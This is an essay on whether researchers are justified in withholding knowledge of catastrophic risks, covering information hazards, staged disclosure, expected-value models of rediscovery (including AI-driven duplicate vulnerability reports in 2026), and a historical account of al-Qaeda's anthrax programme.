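# Whether people who judge that detailed knowledge of a catastrophic risk would do net harm are justified in withholding it

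## What it means to withhold knowledge of a catastrophic risk

Researchers who study how a technology might cause a catastrophe sometimes withhold some of their findings because they expect publication to do more harm than good. This practice raises questions in ethics, biosecurity (the effort to prevent the misuse of biology) and social epistemology (the study of how people come to rely on what others know).

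Suppose Ines works at a small institute that studies the safety of a new technology. After a year of research, she believes she has found a way somebody could use it to kill a very large number of people. She has written the argument down but shown it to nobody, and her funder expects a report in the spring. A colleague could check the reasoning, but then two people would know. An official she once met might get a safeguard built, or might pass the argument around a department. A journal would probably publish it. She could also keep it to herself, and nobody would ever learn that she had made a choice. Her position is awkward because she may be wrong, and the usual way to find out is to show other people the work.

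### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) supplied the standard term for what Ines has on her desk. An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

The definition requires only a risk of harm. Convergence Analysis, a research group concerned with existential risk, points out that a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later proves safe. When nobody has a specific harm in mind, the group prefers "potential information hazard", so that people do not apply the label to all of biology. It also says that people often misuse the term to mean only knowledge that harms whoever has it, such as the ending of a film they have yet to see. Such knowledge does fit the definition, but the worrying cases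 are those in which it harms other people.

Bostrom distinguishes several ways in which dangerous information can spread, and three of them matter for Ines. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as a sequence or a design. In a school exam, the answer sheet is a data hazard because a pupil can cheat by copying it. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, even without details. For example, a diligent pupil who hears that the examiner reuses old questions can look them up and prepare the answers. An attention hazard is a risk that someone creates by drawing notice to something already known or published. If every pupil's textbook has solutions at the back that nobody has noticed, a teacher who forbids the class to look there creates an attention hazard.

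Bostrom argues that drawing attention to dangerous methods matters because a person who wants to do harm has a vast number of methods to search through, and anyone who points out the potent ones shortens the search. Clumsy secrecy can also draw attention. He mentions Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, by his account a rather dull book, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. So Ines cannot assume that a fact is safe to repeat because a library holds it, or that a clumsy silence will go unnoticed.

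Bostrom states that his paper only catalogues the ways in which information can do harm. He does not try to say how common or serious those harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. He suggests that the best response to an information hazard is often to carry on as though it did not exist, because the benefits of information may be so large that societies invest too little in it even after fully counting the hazards. The paper closes with two opposed policies, one more selective about which knowledge to promote and the other committed to free inquiry, and he does not choose between them. The typology can help Ines identify what kind of danger her pages might pose, but not decide whether to hide them.

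People who have to apply the term "information hazard" usually need a narrower definition, because almost any finding could help someone do harm. In *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, a RAND working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) keep Bostrom's definition but add a narrower category, the "information hazard of concern". It covers information that someone could misapply with little or no modification, and that would then pose a significant threat with broad consequences for public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. If Ines is right, her eleven pages may well qualify.

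### Lies, state secrets, trade secrets and research never done

Withholding information here means knowingly not sharing it when one could, without asserting anything false. The last condition distinguishes withholding from lying. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that this person believe it. Silence is not normally a statement, so "lies of omission" are not normally lies, but silence can be a statement when it has an agreed meaning. In the Californian case *People v. Meza* (1987), a prospective juror failed to raise his hand in response to questions; this legally counted as a "no", and he was guilty of perjury. Similarly, if Ines's institute sends round a yearly form on which a blank box means "no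 serious hazards found", leaving the box blank when she has found one could be a lie.

Some writers cited in the encyclopedia reject the traditional view and count silence as lying whenever the silent person intends to deceive. Ines can accept this and still defend herself if she is silent to keep a method from people who would misuse it, and not to make others think that all is well. Carson's *Lying, deception, and related concepts* similarly distinguishes withholding information from deception, which it defines roughly as intentionally causing false beliefs. *The morality of deception* grants that silence can sometimes be deceptive and sometimes wrong, but defends a large, principled distinction between lying or misleading and merely not revealing what one knows.

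True statements can be used to deceive, which goes beyond withholding. In an example from the encyclopedia, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week, and she replies, truthfully, that he has been ill for two weeks, although she had a date with him the night before. If the funder asks Ines what she has been doing and she talks at length about a duller project so that he will think there was nothing else, she has tried to deceive him even if every sentence is true. An argument for withholding does not justify that. She could honestly say, "There is a part of this work that I am not going to discuss," though this may itself create an attention hazard.

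Philosophers disagree about whether merely staying silent needs a defence. Sissela Bok held that every lie needs justification but not every secret does. Mahon, in *Secrets vs. Lies*, argues instead that keeping a secret may also be wrong to some degree, so lying differs from it only in being worse, although he allows that a secret may need very little justification. He relies partly on a distinction between secrecy and reticence. A passenger who does not tell a stranger her salary is merely reticent, because it has no bearing on their conversation, but if she keeps it from her husband, she may be keeping a secret. A lethal danger bears on the people it threatens, so Ines can hardly call her silence reticence. She may have to give reasons on either view, but Mahon would require them from the start, and Bok only once someone has a complaint against her particular secret.

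When a state classifies information, it withholds it under rules. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009 and which the White House's *21st Century Government* page reproduces, allows only designated officials to classify information, and only information that the United States government owns, produces or controls. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. If there is significant doubt about whether to classify information, it stays unclassified. The official must also set a date or event at which the secrecy ends. If they can't set an earlier one, it ends after ten years, which can be extended to twenty-five. The order relaxes these time limits for key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction, the kind of information closest to Ines's. It also forbids officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking or prevent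 embarrassment.

A trade secret protects the person who keeps it. Bostrom uses the term "intellectual property hazard" for the risk that a rival firm will obtain such a secret and weaken the company's competitive position. Ines, by contrast, is staying silent to protect other people, and she may lose a publication as a result. A company can have both motives, and outsiders can't easily tell which one explains its silence about a dangerous process.

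Ines could also have avoided the problem by never doing the research. Bostrom lists this among the milder responses to information hazards, in which people invest less in discovering certain things, without any censorship. But that choice comes earlier and leaves nobody with anything to disclose. Since Ines already has the knowledge, she can stop developing the idea, and she can still take what she has to somebody who might build a defence, which a person who never did the research could not do.

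### Between silence and publication

Ines has many options besides publishing all her work or keeping all of it private. In 2007, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, made this point about research that could be used for good or harm. Its *Responsible Communication of Life Sciences Research with Dual Use Potential* describes the decision about communicating such research as "not necessarily a binary (yes/no) one" and breaks it into content, timing and distribution.

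An author can choose what to publish, when, and to whom. She can publish the whole work, add context about its significance and the safeguards around it, or publish the useful findings without the dangerous part. She can publish at once or wait until a clearly defined point, such as when sharing the work would be less risky. She can let anyone read it, restrict it to selected people who need to know, or keep it from the public altogether. Ines might combine these choices by giving the full eleven pages to two engineers now, a page of general warning to the regulator next month, and the rest to everyone once a safeguard exists. Giving the pages to the engineers is targeted disclosure, which means telling only people who can reduce the risk. Waiting for the safeguard before telling everyone the rest is delayed disclosure.

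CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* applies the same idea to software security. Part of a guide from a centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, it advises everyone involved in a disclosure to keep asking, "Who else needs to know what, and when?" until the answer is nobody. Someone who finds a flaw and works this way makes a series of small decisions and can revise her plan as she learns more.

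Nonlinear, a charity incubator that summarised the writing on information hazards for its own use, adds a few more options. A person who shares the material can word it to make it harder to misuse. Someone who is not ready to share anything can spend longer studying the risks before deciding, or watch whether others are about to reach the same result. Watching matters because of rediscovery, the chance that someone else finds the information independently.

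NSABB and Nonlinear offer Ines different starting points if she cannot decide. NSABB wants scientists to communicate to the fullest extent possible and treats any restriction as a rare exception, so those who withhold research must justify doing so. Nonlinear passes on the contrary consideration that people can disclose a secret later far more easily than they can make a disclosed fact secret again. A short delay with a fixed end point respects both considerations, but they conflict when the delay has no end. Ines may also have less left to withhold than she thinks. NSABB notes that research leaks out at many points before publication, including through funding applications, departmental seminars and the training of students, so a careful reader may already have learned something from the project description in her grant application last year.

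### The private individual

Nobody appointed Ines to decide what the public may know about this danger, and nobody has said how great a risk would justify secrecy. There is also no procedure for challenging her decision. Under the executive order, by contrast, someone with authorised access who thinks a classification is improper can challenge it before an impartial official or panel, with protection from retribution, and can then appeal to an interagency panel. Anyone who wanted to challenge Ines would first have to know that she was keeping quiet.

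The order does cover people who lack classifying authority but produce information they believe needs protection. An agency's employees, contractors, licensees and grantees must safeguard the information and promptly send it to the agency with the relevant expertise, which has thirty days to decide whether to classify it. This route may be open to Ines if a federal grant pays for her work, but probably not if a foundation does. Atanda and colleagues offer institutions a different remedy, in which researchers score a project for the probability and impact of misuse and an independent review entity oversees the judgement. This helps only researchers whose employer has adopted such a scheme.

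The objection that Ines needs no mandate because she commands nobody is fair, but it weakens as the stakes grow. The government can punish people who reveal what it has classified, while Ines merely says nothing, and anyone else who finds the same thing remains free to publish it. People decide what to mention all the time without needing anyone's permission. This gives the objection some force and explains why Bok's view of secrecy is attractive. But if Ines is wrong to stay silent, the people who might have built a defence will not build it, and those who bear the result will mostly be strangers who had no say.

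People who withhold knowledge may never find out whether they were right to. CERT/CC notes that data on the results of non-disclosure are scarce because the software flaws are, by definition, hidden from the public. A bad decision to publish can leave evidence that critics point to, but a bad decision to withhold may leave only unpublished papers, so neither Ines nor anyone else can learn from the mistake. Governments have not solved this problem even with named officials and expiry dates, as the White House presented Obama's order as a response to over-classification. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who says one cause of the problem is that people in a culture of secrecy gain status from access to deeper secrets. There is no obvious reason why this incentive wouldn't affect private researchers too.

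### The argument in five premises

The case for withholding, as Ines might make it to herself, has five premises:

1. Release would help someone cause harm.
2. The harm that release would add exceeds the harm it would prevent.
3. No more limited disclosure would do better than silence.
4. Her estimate of all this is reliable enough to act on.
5. Nobody has a claim to the knowledge that outweighs the danger.

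The researcher needs all of these premises to justify her silence. Bostrom's catalogue makes the first plausible in a general way, since it describes how information can help people do harm. It doesn't support the second, which requires weighing harms against benefits, which he set aside. A researcher who says "I cannot publish this, it is dangerous" has usually stated only the first. Even if she establishes the second, she has shown only that silence is better than full publication. If the third premise fails, her own reasoning commits her to warning the engineers or setting a date for disclosure.

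The fourth premise concerns whether Ines is justified in relying on her own unchecked figures, which she might not be even if she is right about every harm. Her estimate also changes if other people have the same knowledge, because the most optimistic of them may publish it whatever the rest decide (the unilateralist's curse). The fifth premise concerns the people at risk, who may have a right to know of a danger even when telling them makes it somewhat worse. One test of whether she respects that right is whether she could openly state and defend the policy she follows in secret (the publicity principle).

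The sections that follow test these premises, starting with the comparison of harms.

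## Weighing release against silence by expected value

Ines's second premise is that publication would add more harm than it would prevent. One way to test this is to put both effects on a single scale, the probability of a catastrophe, and subtract:

value of a statement = survival gained through preparedness − risk added by informing bad actors

Suppose publishing Ines's eleven pages would prompt engineers to build a safeguard that lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points. It would also give the method to people who might use it, which raises the probability by 0.1 points. Publishing would then lower the probability by 0.1 points overall, so she should publish. If the two figures were swapped, she should not. The formula leaves out scientific progress and Ines's career, which is a fair simplification when the feared harm is so much larger.

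A more serious omission is rediscovery. The formula compares publication with a world in which nobody else ever learns the method, but someone else could find it next year and publish or use it. Ines's silence would then prevent only the harm that would have occurred before the rediscovery.

### A worked example with invented numbers

All the figures here are invented. In any given year there is a 10% chance that somebody else finds the method and publishes it, so the average wait is ten years (one divided by 0.1). While the method is public, it adds 0.01 percentage points a year to the risk of catastrophe. If Ines publishes today instead of leaving it to the next person, she adds on average ten years of that risk, or 0.1 points in all. (Simply adding up the years is accurate enough when the yearly risks are this small.)

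She has to weigh this against the benefit of letting engineers start on a defence as soon as she publishes. Silence is better by 0.05 points if the earlier start removes 0.05 points of risk, but release is better by 0.1 points if it removes 0.2.

More generally, let *r* be the yearly risk that publication adds, *λ* the yearly rate of rediscovery, and *B* the risk that an earlier defence removes. Then Ines should publish if *B* is greater than *r*/*λ*. In the table, *r* stays at 0.01 points and only *λ* varies.

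| Rediscovery per year | Average delay | Risk added by release | Verdict if defence removes 0.05 points | Verdict if defence removes 0.2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 years | 0.5 points | silence | silence |
| 5% | 20 years | 0.2 points | silence | tie |
| 10% | 10 years | 0.1 points | silence | release |
| 20% | 5 years | 0.05 points | tie | release |
| 50% | 2 years | 0.02 points | release | release |

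Ines can therefore move from one verdict to the other without changing her mind about how dangerous the method is.

Doubling the value of the defence, doubling the rediscovery rate and halving the yearly risk all shift the inequality by the same factor. But the rediscovery rate also affects what a defence is worth. If the industry will replace the technology in ten years anyway, the chance that somebody finds the method before then is about 65% at a rediscovery rate of 10% a year, and about 89% at 20%. If some of those people are hostile, a safeguard is worth more at the higher rate. Faster rediscovery therefore reduces the harm that release adds and makes release more useful, so the result depends more on the rediscovery rate than on the other two inputs. The yearly risk may still be the number Ines knows least about, and the evidence on misuse needs separate treatment.

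It also matters who the next finder is. If he publishes, engineers start their safeguard then, so silence only delays the dangerous years before they finish it. If he is hostile, there may be no safeguard when he acts. A contributor to *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), a discussion on an open-source security mailing list, described the same problem for people who keep a software flaw private while they fix it. A well-meaning second finder sends them a duplicate report, but a hostile one attacks their users while they are still keeping the flaw secret.

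Whether experts would rediscover a hazard can be a poor guide to whether the people Ines fears would. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) point out in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that a few highly sophisticated adversaries will probably find an easy hazard by themselves, so hiding it from them achieves little. Many unsophisticated adversaries might never take even an easy step unless somebody showed it to them. Silence can be worth keeping against this second group even if any specialist could repeat the work, at least until a specialist publishes it.

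### How often other people find the same thing

Scientists sometimes reach the same result separately, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus. A list of such cases can't show how often this happens, because it leaves out the findings that only one person ever made. In a case closer to Ines's, recounted by Lewis and colleagues, the virologist Ron Fouchier presented work in 2011 on whether the H5N1 bird flu virus could become contagious between mammals. Another virologist, Yoshihiro Kawaoka, ran a different type of experiment and reached the same general conclusion. If either had kept quiet, the world would have learned much the same thing from the other's paper. But both were specialists in the same field, and an odd finding by an outsider might go unrepeated for much longer.

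In software, it is possible to count how often people independently find the same flaw, because they often report flaws to the vendor, who can see when two reports match. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart 2017), a RAND study, examined more than 200 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) from 2002 to 2016, all for flaws that had no public fix when they were found. Outsiders found and disclosed under 1% of a given stockpile within 90 days, about 5.7% within a year, and 40% over the full fourteen years. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average, although a quarter lasted no more than a year and a half.

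Ines could reach opposite verdicts depending on which of these figures she uses. A rate of 5.7% a year implies an average delay of about 17.5 years, so at her invented yearly risk, release would add 0.175 points. If she uses the average life of 6.9 years instead, release would add only 0.069. With a defence worth 0.1 points, she should stay silent under the first figure and publish under the second. The first measures how much of a stockpile others disclose in a year and the second how long an exploit lasts, but a researcher looking for a single number might reasonably pick either.

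Jason Healey of Columbia University objected that Ablon and Bogart could count only the rediscoveries that became public (The Intercept, 2017). Their data would not include a foreign government or criminal group that found the same flaw and kept it for its own use. Ines worries most about those finders, so she should treat 5.7% as a minimum even for software.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, checked for duplicate reports of 2,679 flaws, most of them serious, in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. At least two independent parties had reported 12.7% of the flaws, with the share ranging from 3.5% for OpenSSL to 21.9% for Android. An earlier version of the paper, whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017), had put the rate at 15% to 20% within a year.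 The researchers lowered it after discovering that some of Chrome's duplicates came from Google's own testing software or from one person reporting twice.

They still think their count is too low. Hardly anyone reports a flaw again once a fix is out, so for some open-source projects a second report has as little as a week to arrive. Records are also incomplete. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for three years before two teams found it within days of each other, yet OpenSSL's own page credits only one finder.

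Heartbleed also shows a weakness in the model, which assumes that rediscovery is equally likely every year. For Chrome and Android, Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. Some of this clustering may exist only because the counting stops early. But whatever led Ines to her method, such as a new instrument or a recent paper, may have reached other people at about the same time. If so, rediscovery is most likely now, and a year without it would give her some reason to expect a longer delay than she first did.

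The two studies also looked at different groups. Ablon and Bogart suggest that people who build private exploits may look for different flaws, and use different techniques, from people who intend to report what they find. If so, the rate of rediscovery depends partly on how similar the searchers are.

### What AI-assisted discovery had changed by 2026

By the spring of 2026, many of those searchers were using similar AI tools. In March, the Linux developer Willy Tarreau wrote in *Significant raise of reports* (wtarreau, 2026) that the kernel's security list had gone from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day. Most of the new reports were correct. Every day, different people were also reporting the same bug, which he said had never happened before. A month later, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Greg KH, 2026) said that separate groups were sending kernel developers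 the same issue within the few days it takes to merge a fix. In the same discussion, Bagnall (2026) estimated that people reported "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in the file-sharing software Samba more than once.

These are maintainers' impressions of their own inboxes, and they don't give a rate comparable with the 2017 figures. One participant, the vendor ROI AI (2026), disputed them. It had sent about a dozen reports to one large project without anyone calling them duplicates, and saw little evidence of a problem. The sample is small and the company has a commercial interest, but its experience suggests that the rate may differ between projects.

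The Linux kernel's developers changed their documentation to require people to report AI-found bugs publicly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*. Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use* quotes the reason, which is that such findings "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers". In terms of the model, the developers had concluded that the delay gained by secrecy was now too short to be worth the trouble.

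Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a preprint not yet peer reviewed, make the same point about the usual practice of giving a vendor about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, which rests on the assumption that discovery is scarce. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attempts to exploit it began before the agreed period of secrecy had ended. The number of publicly recorded vulnerabilities also more than doubled, from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. AI's share of that increase is unclear, because fewer than 3% of the records name an AI system as the finder and most name no tool.

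Faster rediscovery alone does not settle whether to publish, because AI may also make publication more dangerous. Bagnall notes that language models make it easier to build an exploit from a patch or an announcement. If the yearly risk and the rediscovery rate both triple, *r*/*λ* does not change. Lbath and colleagues cite demonstrations in which models built exploits from public fixes within hours, but they found no noticeable change in how soon recorded attacks followed disclosure.

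Joos (2026) reports less reassuring figures from the security company VulnCheck, which found that the median time from disclosure to the first confirmed attack fell from 120 days to 80. Lbath and colleagues' median is poorly suited to detecting such a fall because they calculated it only from flaws that appeared in an official list of attacks within 90 days. But VulnCheck also found confirmed attacks on only 1.3% of the flaws it traced to AI, roughly the usual proportion.

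How much of this applies to Ines depends on how she found her method. Software is unusual in that thousands of people can search the same code at once and test what they find in minutes. If her method follows from published papers and a question that anybody could put to a widely available model, she should assume that others have asked it. If it depends on a year of unpublished measurements, she can learn little from the Linux developers' experience. In an intermediate case, only a model with restricted access could have made the discovery. Lbath and colleagues found that models anyone can download took about ten to fourteen months to match the first systems at finding and confirming software flaws. If the same held in her field, she would have a lead of about a year. Release would then add only 0.01 points of risk in her example, and even the weaker defence would justify it.

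### Irreversibility

A researcher who can't settle these numbers may rely on Nonlinear's point that she can still publish later if she waits, but can't undo publication. This gives her a reason to wait even when the expected value slightly favours release.

Suppose Ines thinks an early safeguard is equally likely to remove 0.05 or 0.2 points of risk. The average is 0.125, and release adds 0.1, so if she had to decide today, she would publish for an expected gain of 0.025 points. Suppose also that two more years of study would tell her which figure is right. She would then publish if it were 0.2, gaining 0.1 points, and stay silent if it were 0.05, losing nothing. The expected gain from waiting is therefore 0.05 points, twice the gain from publishing now.

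That calculation assumes that waiting two years does no harm. If the delay loses 0.05 points in the case where she should have published, because the safeguard arrives later or someone hostile makes the discovery first, waiting no longer has an advantage. Waiting also has no advantage if she learns nothing in the meantime, which is a real possibility for someone who has shown her work to nobody. So the irreversibility of publication justifies silence only if she also expects to learn something useful while she waits and to be able to act on it afterwards.

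She may not be able to act on it, because silence can become irreversible too. When a technology is new, its designers can often remove a danger cheaply. Once other people have built on it, the same change may mean replacing everything that depends on it. For example, many serious security flaws arise because some older programming languages let programs misuse the computer's memory, which newer languages largely prevent. Lbath and colleagues report that, with the newer languages, memory errors fell from 76% of Android's platform vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. But that evidence concerns new code, and they list the conversion of large existing programs as an unsolved problem. Persuading the designers of the older languages to rule out such errors at the start would have saved later programmers an enormous amount of work, but a warning given today comes too late to do that.

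Ablon and Bogart describe an extreme version, "immortal" vulnerabilities, which will stay in a product forever because its vendor no longer maintains it. A researcher who waits until the vendor has stopped maintaining the product can still publish, but nobody is left to fix the flaw.

The harm from publication is also not always permanent. The public can't unlearn a method, but engineers can sometimes make it useless, and a flaw is safe to discuss once everyone has patched it. A catastrophe is equally final whether it happens because somebody published or because nobody built a defence. The asymmetry that Nonlinear describes is real, but it applies to information, and Ines ultimately cares about outcomes.

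Her technology is new, so she should be especially wary of waiting indefinitely. She can cite irreversibility to defend a delay that ends before the designers have committed themselves, but it counts against a longer one. Telling only the designers might preserve both options, but the two-option model leaves out this third course.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous harm

Some people think the stakes make this kind of arithmetic unnecessary. They argue that if there is even a one-in-a-million chance that Ines's pages lead to the deaths of eight billion people, publishing them causes 8,000 deaths in expectation. In their view, no journal article is worth that, so she should keep quiet.

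This leaves out the catastrophes that silence could cause. If there is also a one-in-a-million chance that eight billion people die because nobody built the safeguard, the expected toll of silence is also 8,000 deaths. The size of the harm is the same on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels out, and Ines still has to ask whether catastrophe is more likely if she publishes or if she doesn't.

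Ablon and Bogart describe the same reasoning leading to the opposite conclusion. They write that some may argue for immediate disclosure if there is any chance of an adversary finding the same flaw, because the potential consequences are so severe. They also note that others could treat the low probability of rediscovery as a reason to keep a stockpile. The reasoning can support either course, depending on which catastrophe one thinks of first, so it can't be used to choose between them.

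Silence can contribute to a catastrophe even when nobody is malicious. Lewis and colleagues describe a case from 2001, in which Australian researchers who wanted to control mouse populations altered a mouse virus and found that it killed vaccinated mice. People worried that someone might alter smallpox in a similar way. The Australian government still thought publication was safer, largely because another team might make the same kind of change to a contagious virus without realising what could happen. Some critics thought the information could only endanger society. Some experts later said the paper had been useful because it prompted work on drugs against smallpox in case a vaccine was not enough.

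The argument from enormous stakes works in one kind of case, where a piece of information has no defensive use and nobody is likely to stumble into the danger without it. Silence then carries almost no risk of catastrophe, and release has only ordinary benefits, such as a publication or somewhat faster progress in the field. Even a very small chance of mass death can outweigh those benefits. An exact recipe may meet these conditions even when a warning about the same danger does not. A researcher who relies on the argument therefore has to show that silence is close to harmless, which an estimate of how bad misuse would be does not establish.

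At probabilities this low, she also has trouble telling whether publishing or staying silent is riskier. Nobody can say confidently whether the chance of disaster is one in a million if she publishes and two in a million if she doesn't, or the reverse. Any error in her reasoning is likely to be much larger than the difference between the two.

### When uncertainty favours caution

Lewis and colleagues argue that uncertainty about how hazardous a piece of information is should usually make people more cautious, because underestimating the hazard has worse consequences than overestimating it.

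The arithmetic behind the rule is sound when the harm could be far greater than its most likely level. Ines might think there is a 90% chance that publication would add 0.005 points of risk a year and a 10% chance that it would add 0.1. Over ten years, the likelier figure comes to 0.05 points, so a defence worth 0.1 points would justify release. But the probability-weighted average is 0.0145 points a year, or 0.145 over ten years, and on that basis she should stay silent. Most of that expected harm comes from the less likely case, which she would ignore if she planned only for the likelier one.

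The rule fails when the benefit of release is uncertain in the same way. Suppose the safeguard would probably remove 0.05 points of risk, but there is a 10% chance that the danger is much easier to stumble into than Ines supposes, in which case the safeguard would remove a full point. Its average value is then also 0.145 points, and the comparison is a tie. Someone who applies the rule only to misuse has assumed from the start that uncertainty about the benefit doesn't matter.

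Sometimes it isn't clear whether releasing or withholding information is the more cautious choice. In the H5N1 case, Lewis and colleagues suggest thinking of nature as one of the bad actors. Wider disclosure of the research could help someone who wanted to cause a pandemic, while less disclosure could keep public health workers from recognizing signs that the natural virus was becoming more dangerous. By the time of their 2018 paper, the World Health Organization had confirmed 860 human cases since 2003, 454 of them fatal.

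Withholding information can also prolong the uncertainty that motivated it. In 2013, researchers announced a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins didn't neutralise in their tests. They and the journal agreed to withhold its genetic sequence until someone developed a treatment. Lewis and colleagues point out that this severely limited how many groups could work on one. When other laboratories eventually received the bacteria that produce the toxin, they found that the sequence was less unusual than the first team had thought, and that an existing antitoxin worked.

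Nobody could have known this at the start, and withholding the sequence may have looked reasonable given what the first team believed. But their belief was mistaken, and it took longer to correct because few others had the material. Lewis and colleagues themselves add that information which clarifies a hazard is very valuable. Ines could get such information most easily from the colleague who could check her reasoning. If she refuses to show him the eleven pages because she is unsure how dangerous they are, she will probably stay unsure.

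## How much published information helps people who want to do harm

In her worked example, Ines made up the figure of 0.01 points a year for the risk added by publication. For a better estimate, she would have to work out who might read her eleven pages and what they could do that they couldn't before.

Her first premise is only that releasing the information would help someone cause harm. This is nearly always true, because somebody could find a bad use for almost any technical paper. The premise supports withholding the information only if the help is substantial.

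### What makes a piece of information dangerous

Lewis and colleagues suggest judging information by how much capacity for harm it adds to what is already widely available. If three textbooks together explain most of Ines's method, she should count only the part they leave out.

A harmful project usually needs several pieces of information, which Lewis and colleagues compare to the pieces of a puzzle. Publishing one piece does little harm while many others are missing, and the hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous. Suppose a capable group needs four pieces and could work out three of them in a month each, but would need five years for the fourth. A paper that supplies the fourth piece saves the group five years, compared with a month for any of the others. A reviewer who asks only whether a paper is relevant to a weapon would treat the two kinds of paper alike.

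The hardest part for someone planning harm to obtain could be a general technique with many peaceful uses, or the practical skill to carry out a known technique, rather than an experimental result, and a list of forbidden findings would miss both the technique and the skill.

Information can also make up for something else a group lacks. A group with plenty of money but no specialists gains more from a procedure a technician could follow than from a discovery only a specialist could use. So Ines needs to know what the people she fears lack. If they already have the knowledge and lack only equipment, her pages may not help them unless she describes a way to do without the equipment.

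Judgements about how much a publication helps people who want to do harm go out of date. A published genetic sequence is of little use to people who can't build anything from it, but it becomes more dangerous as the cost of building from it falls. Lewis and colleagues therefore advise researchers to consider the likely future hazard as well as the present one.

### Who could find it and who could use it

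A fact that is easy to rediscover can be safe or risky to publish, depending on who might misuse it. Keeping it secret mainly hinders unsophisticated people, so Lewis and colleagues are more willing to share it when they fear misuse only by a few sophisticated groups.

But an unsophisticated person would also have to carry out the plan, and someone who can't make an easy discovery often can't use it either. Publication matters only if the reader would not have found the fact otherwise and could use it. If *q* is the chance that he would find it anyway, and *u* the chance that he could use it once he had it, publication raises the chance of harm from him by (1 − *q*) × *u*. This assumes he is already looking for a way to do harm. The figures in the table are invented.

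| Possible misuser | Would find it anyway (*q*) | Could use it (*u*) | Added by publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laboratory | 95% | 50% | 2.5 points |
| Small group with some trained scientists | 40% | 20% | 12 points |
| Untrained individual | 5% | 0.1% | 0.095 points |

Here the small group is the greatest worry, since it would take about 126 untrained individuals to add as much risk as one such group. There may be far more than 126 of them, in which case the advice to worry about unsophisticated people still holds. But that conclusion depends heavily on *u*, because the number of untrained people doesn't matter if they have no real chance of using the information.

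The table also treats finding a fact as a matter of ability, but some people could find it easily and have never thought to look. Lewis and colleagues cite the Geneva protocols, in which governments publicly repudiated biological weapons. Japan took this as a sign that Western powers thought the weapons were useful, and it developed and used its own in the Second World War. Japan already had the scientists, and on this account the protocols gave it a reason to put them to work on these weapons.

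Some people who could use dangerous information have no wish to hurt anyone. *Bioinfohazards*, by Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, covers careless actors as well as malicious ones, and describes a real case from New Zealand. Australia had used a rabbit disease for pest control, and organisations asked the New Zealand government to approve it there too, but the government refused. In 1997 the disease began to spread anyway, and the authorities believe that farmers had smuggled it in and released it. The farmers didn't need to discover anything, because they already knew from Australia that the disease worked.

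### What al-Qaeda took from Western warnings

Writers on information hazards often cite al-Qaeda's biological programme as proof that publicity can help terrorists. The evidence comes largely from a computer that a journalist bought in Kabul after the American-led invasion of Afghanistan in 2001. The computer held a message, dated 15 April 1999, from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, to Muhammad Atif, head of the group's military committee. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes the message at length.

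Zawahiri had been reading a book about chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that the group had learned of them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly saying how simple they were to make from ordinary materials. He may have meant William Cohen, the American defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said, with great exaggeration, that the same amount of anthrax spread over Washington would kill half the population.

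The message is good evidence of an attention hazard, but it doesn't establish that Western warnings created al-Qaeda's wish for such weapons. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, said the group became interested after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin in 1995. Al-Qaeda had set up a committee on weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s, and bin Laden called acquiring them a religious duty in 1998, the year before the message. Harmouch (2026) also attributes the group's work on these weapons to a longstanding ambition. Lewis and colleagues go further than the evidence allows when they write that American concern prompted the programme. A more cautious reading is that the warnings directed an existing ambition towards biology and made the task look easy.

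The message also asked Atif to find someone who could obtain several books and articles from scientific journals. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, the programme began in May 1999, and Zawahiri was asking for the articles, not repeating the experiments in them. A Pakistani microbiologist working for al-Qaeda claimed to have visited a high-containment laboratory, apparently in Britain. Atanda and colleagues badly overstate what happened when they write that Zawahiri began the programme in 2001, replicated methods from the journal articles, and had that laboratory built with the open literature as his only guide.

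Zawahiri did not expect reading to be enough. In the same message, he wrote that looking for a specialist was the "fastest, safest, and cheapest way". The programme had a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. The microbiologist it recruited complained about the lack of money and failed to obtain either a dangerous strain of anthrax or vaccines for the staff. Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. The replacement, a Malaysian with a bachelor's degree, worked in Kandahar until the invasion forced al-Qaeda to abandon the laboratory. He then approached a microbiologist at an Indonesian institute, who refused to help.

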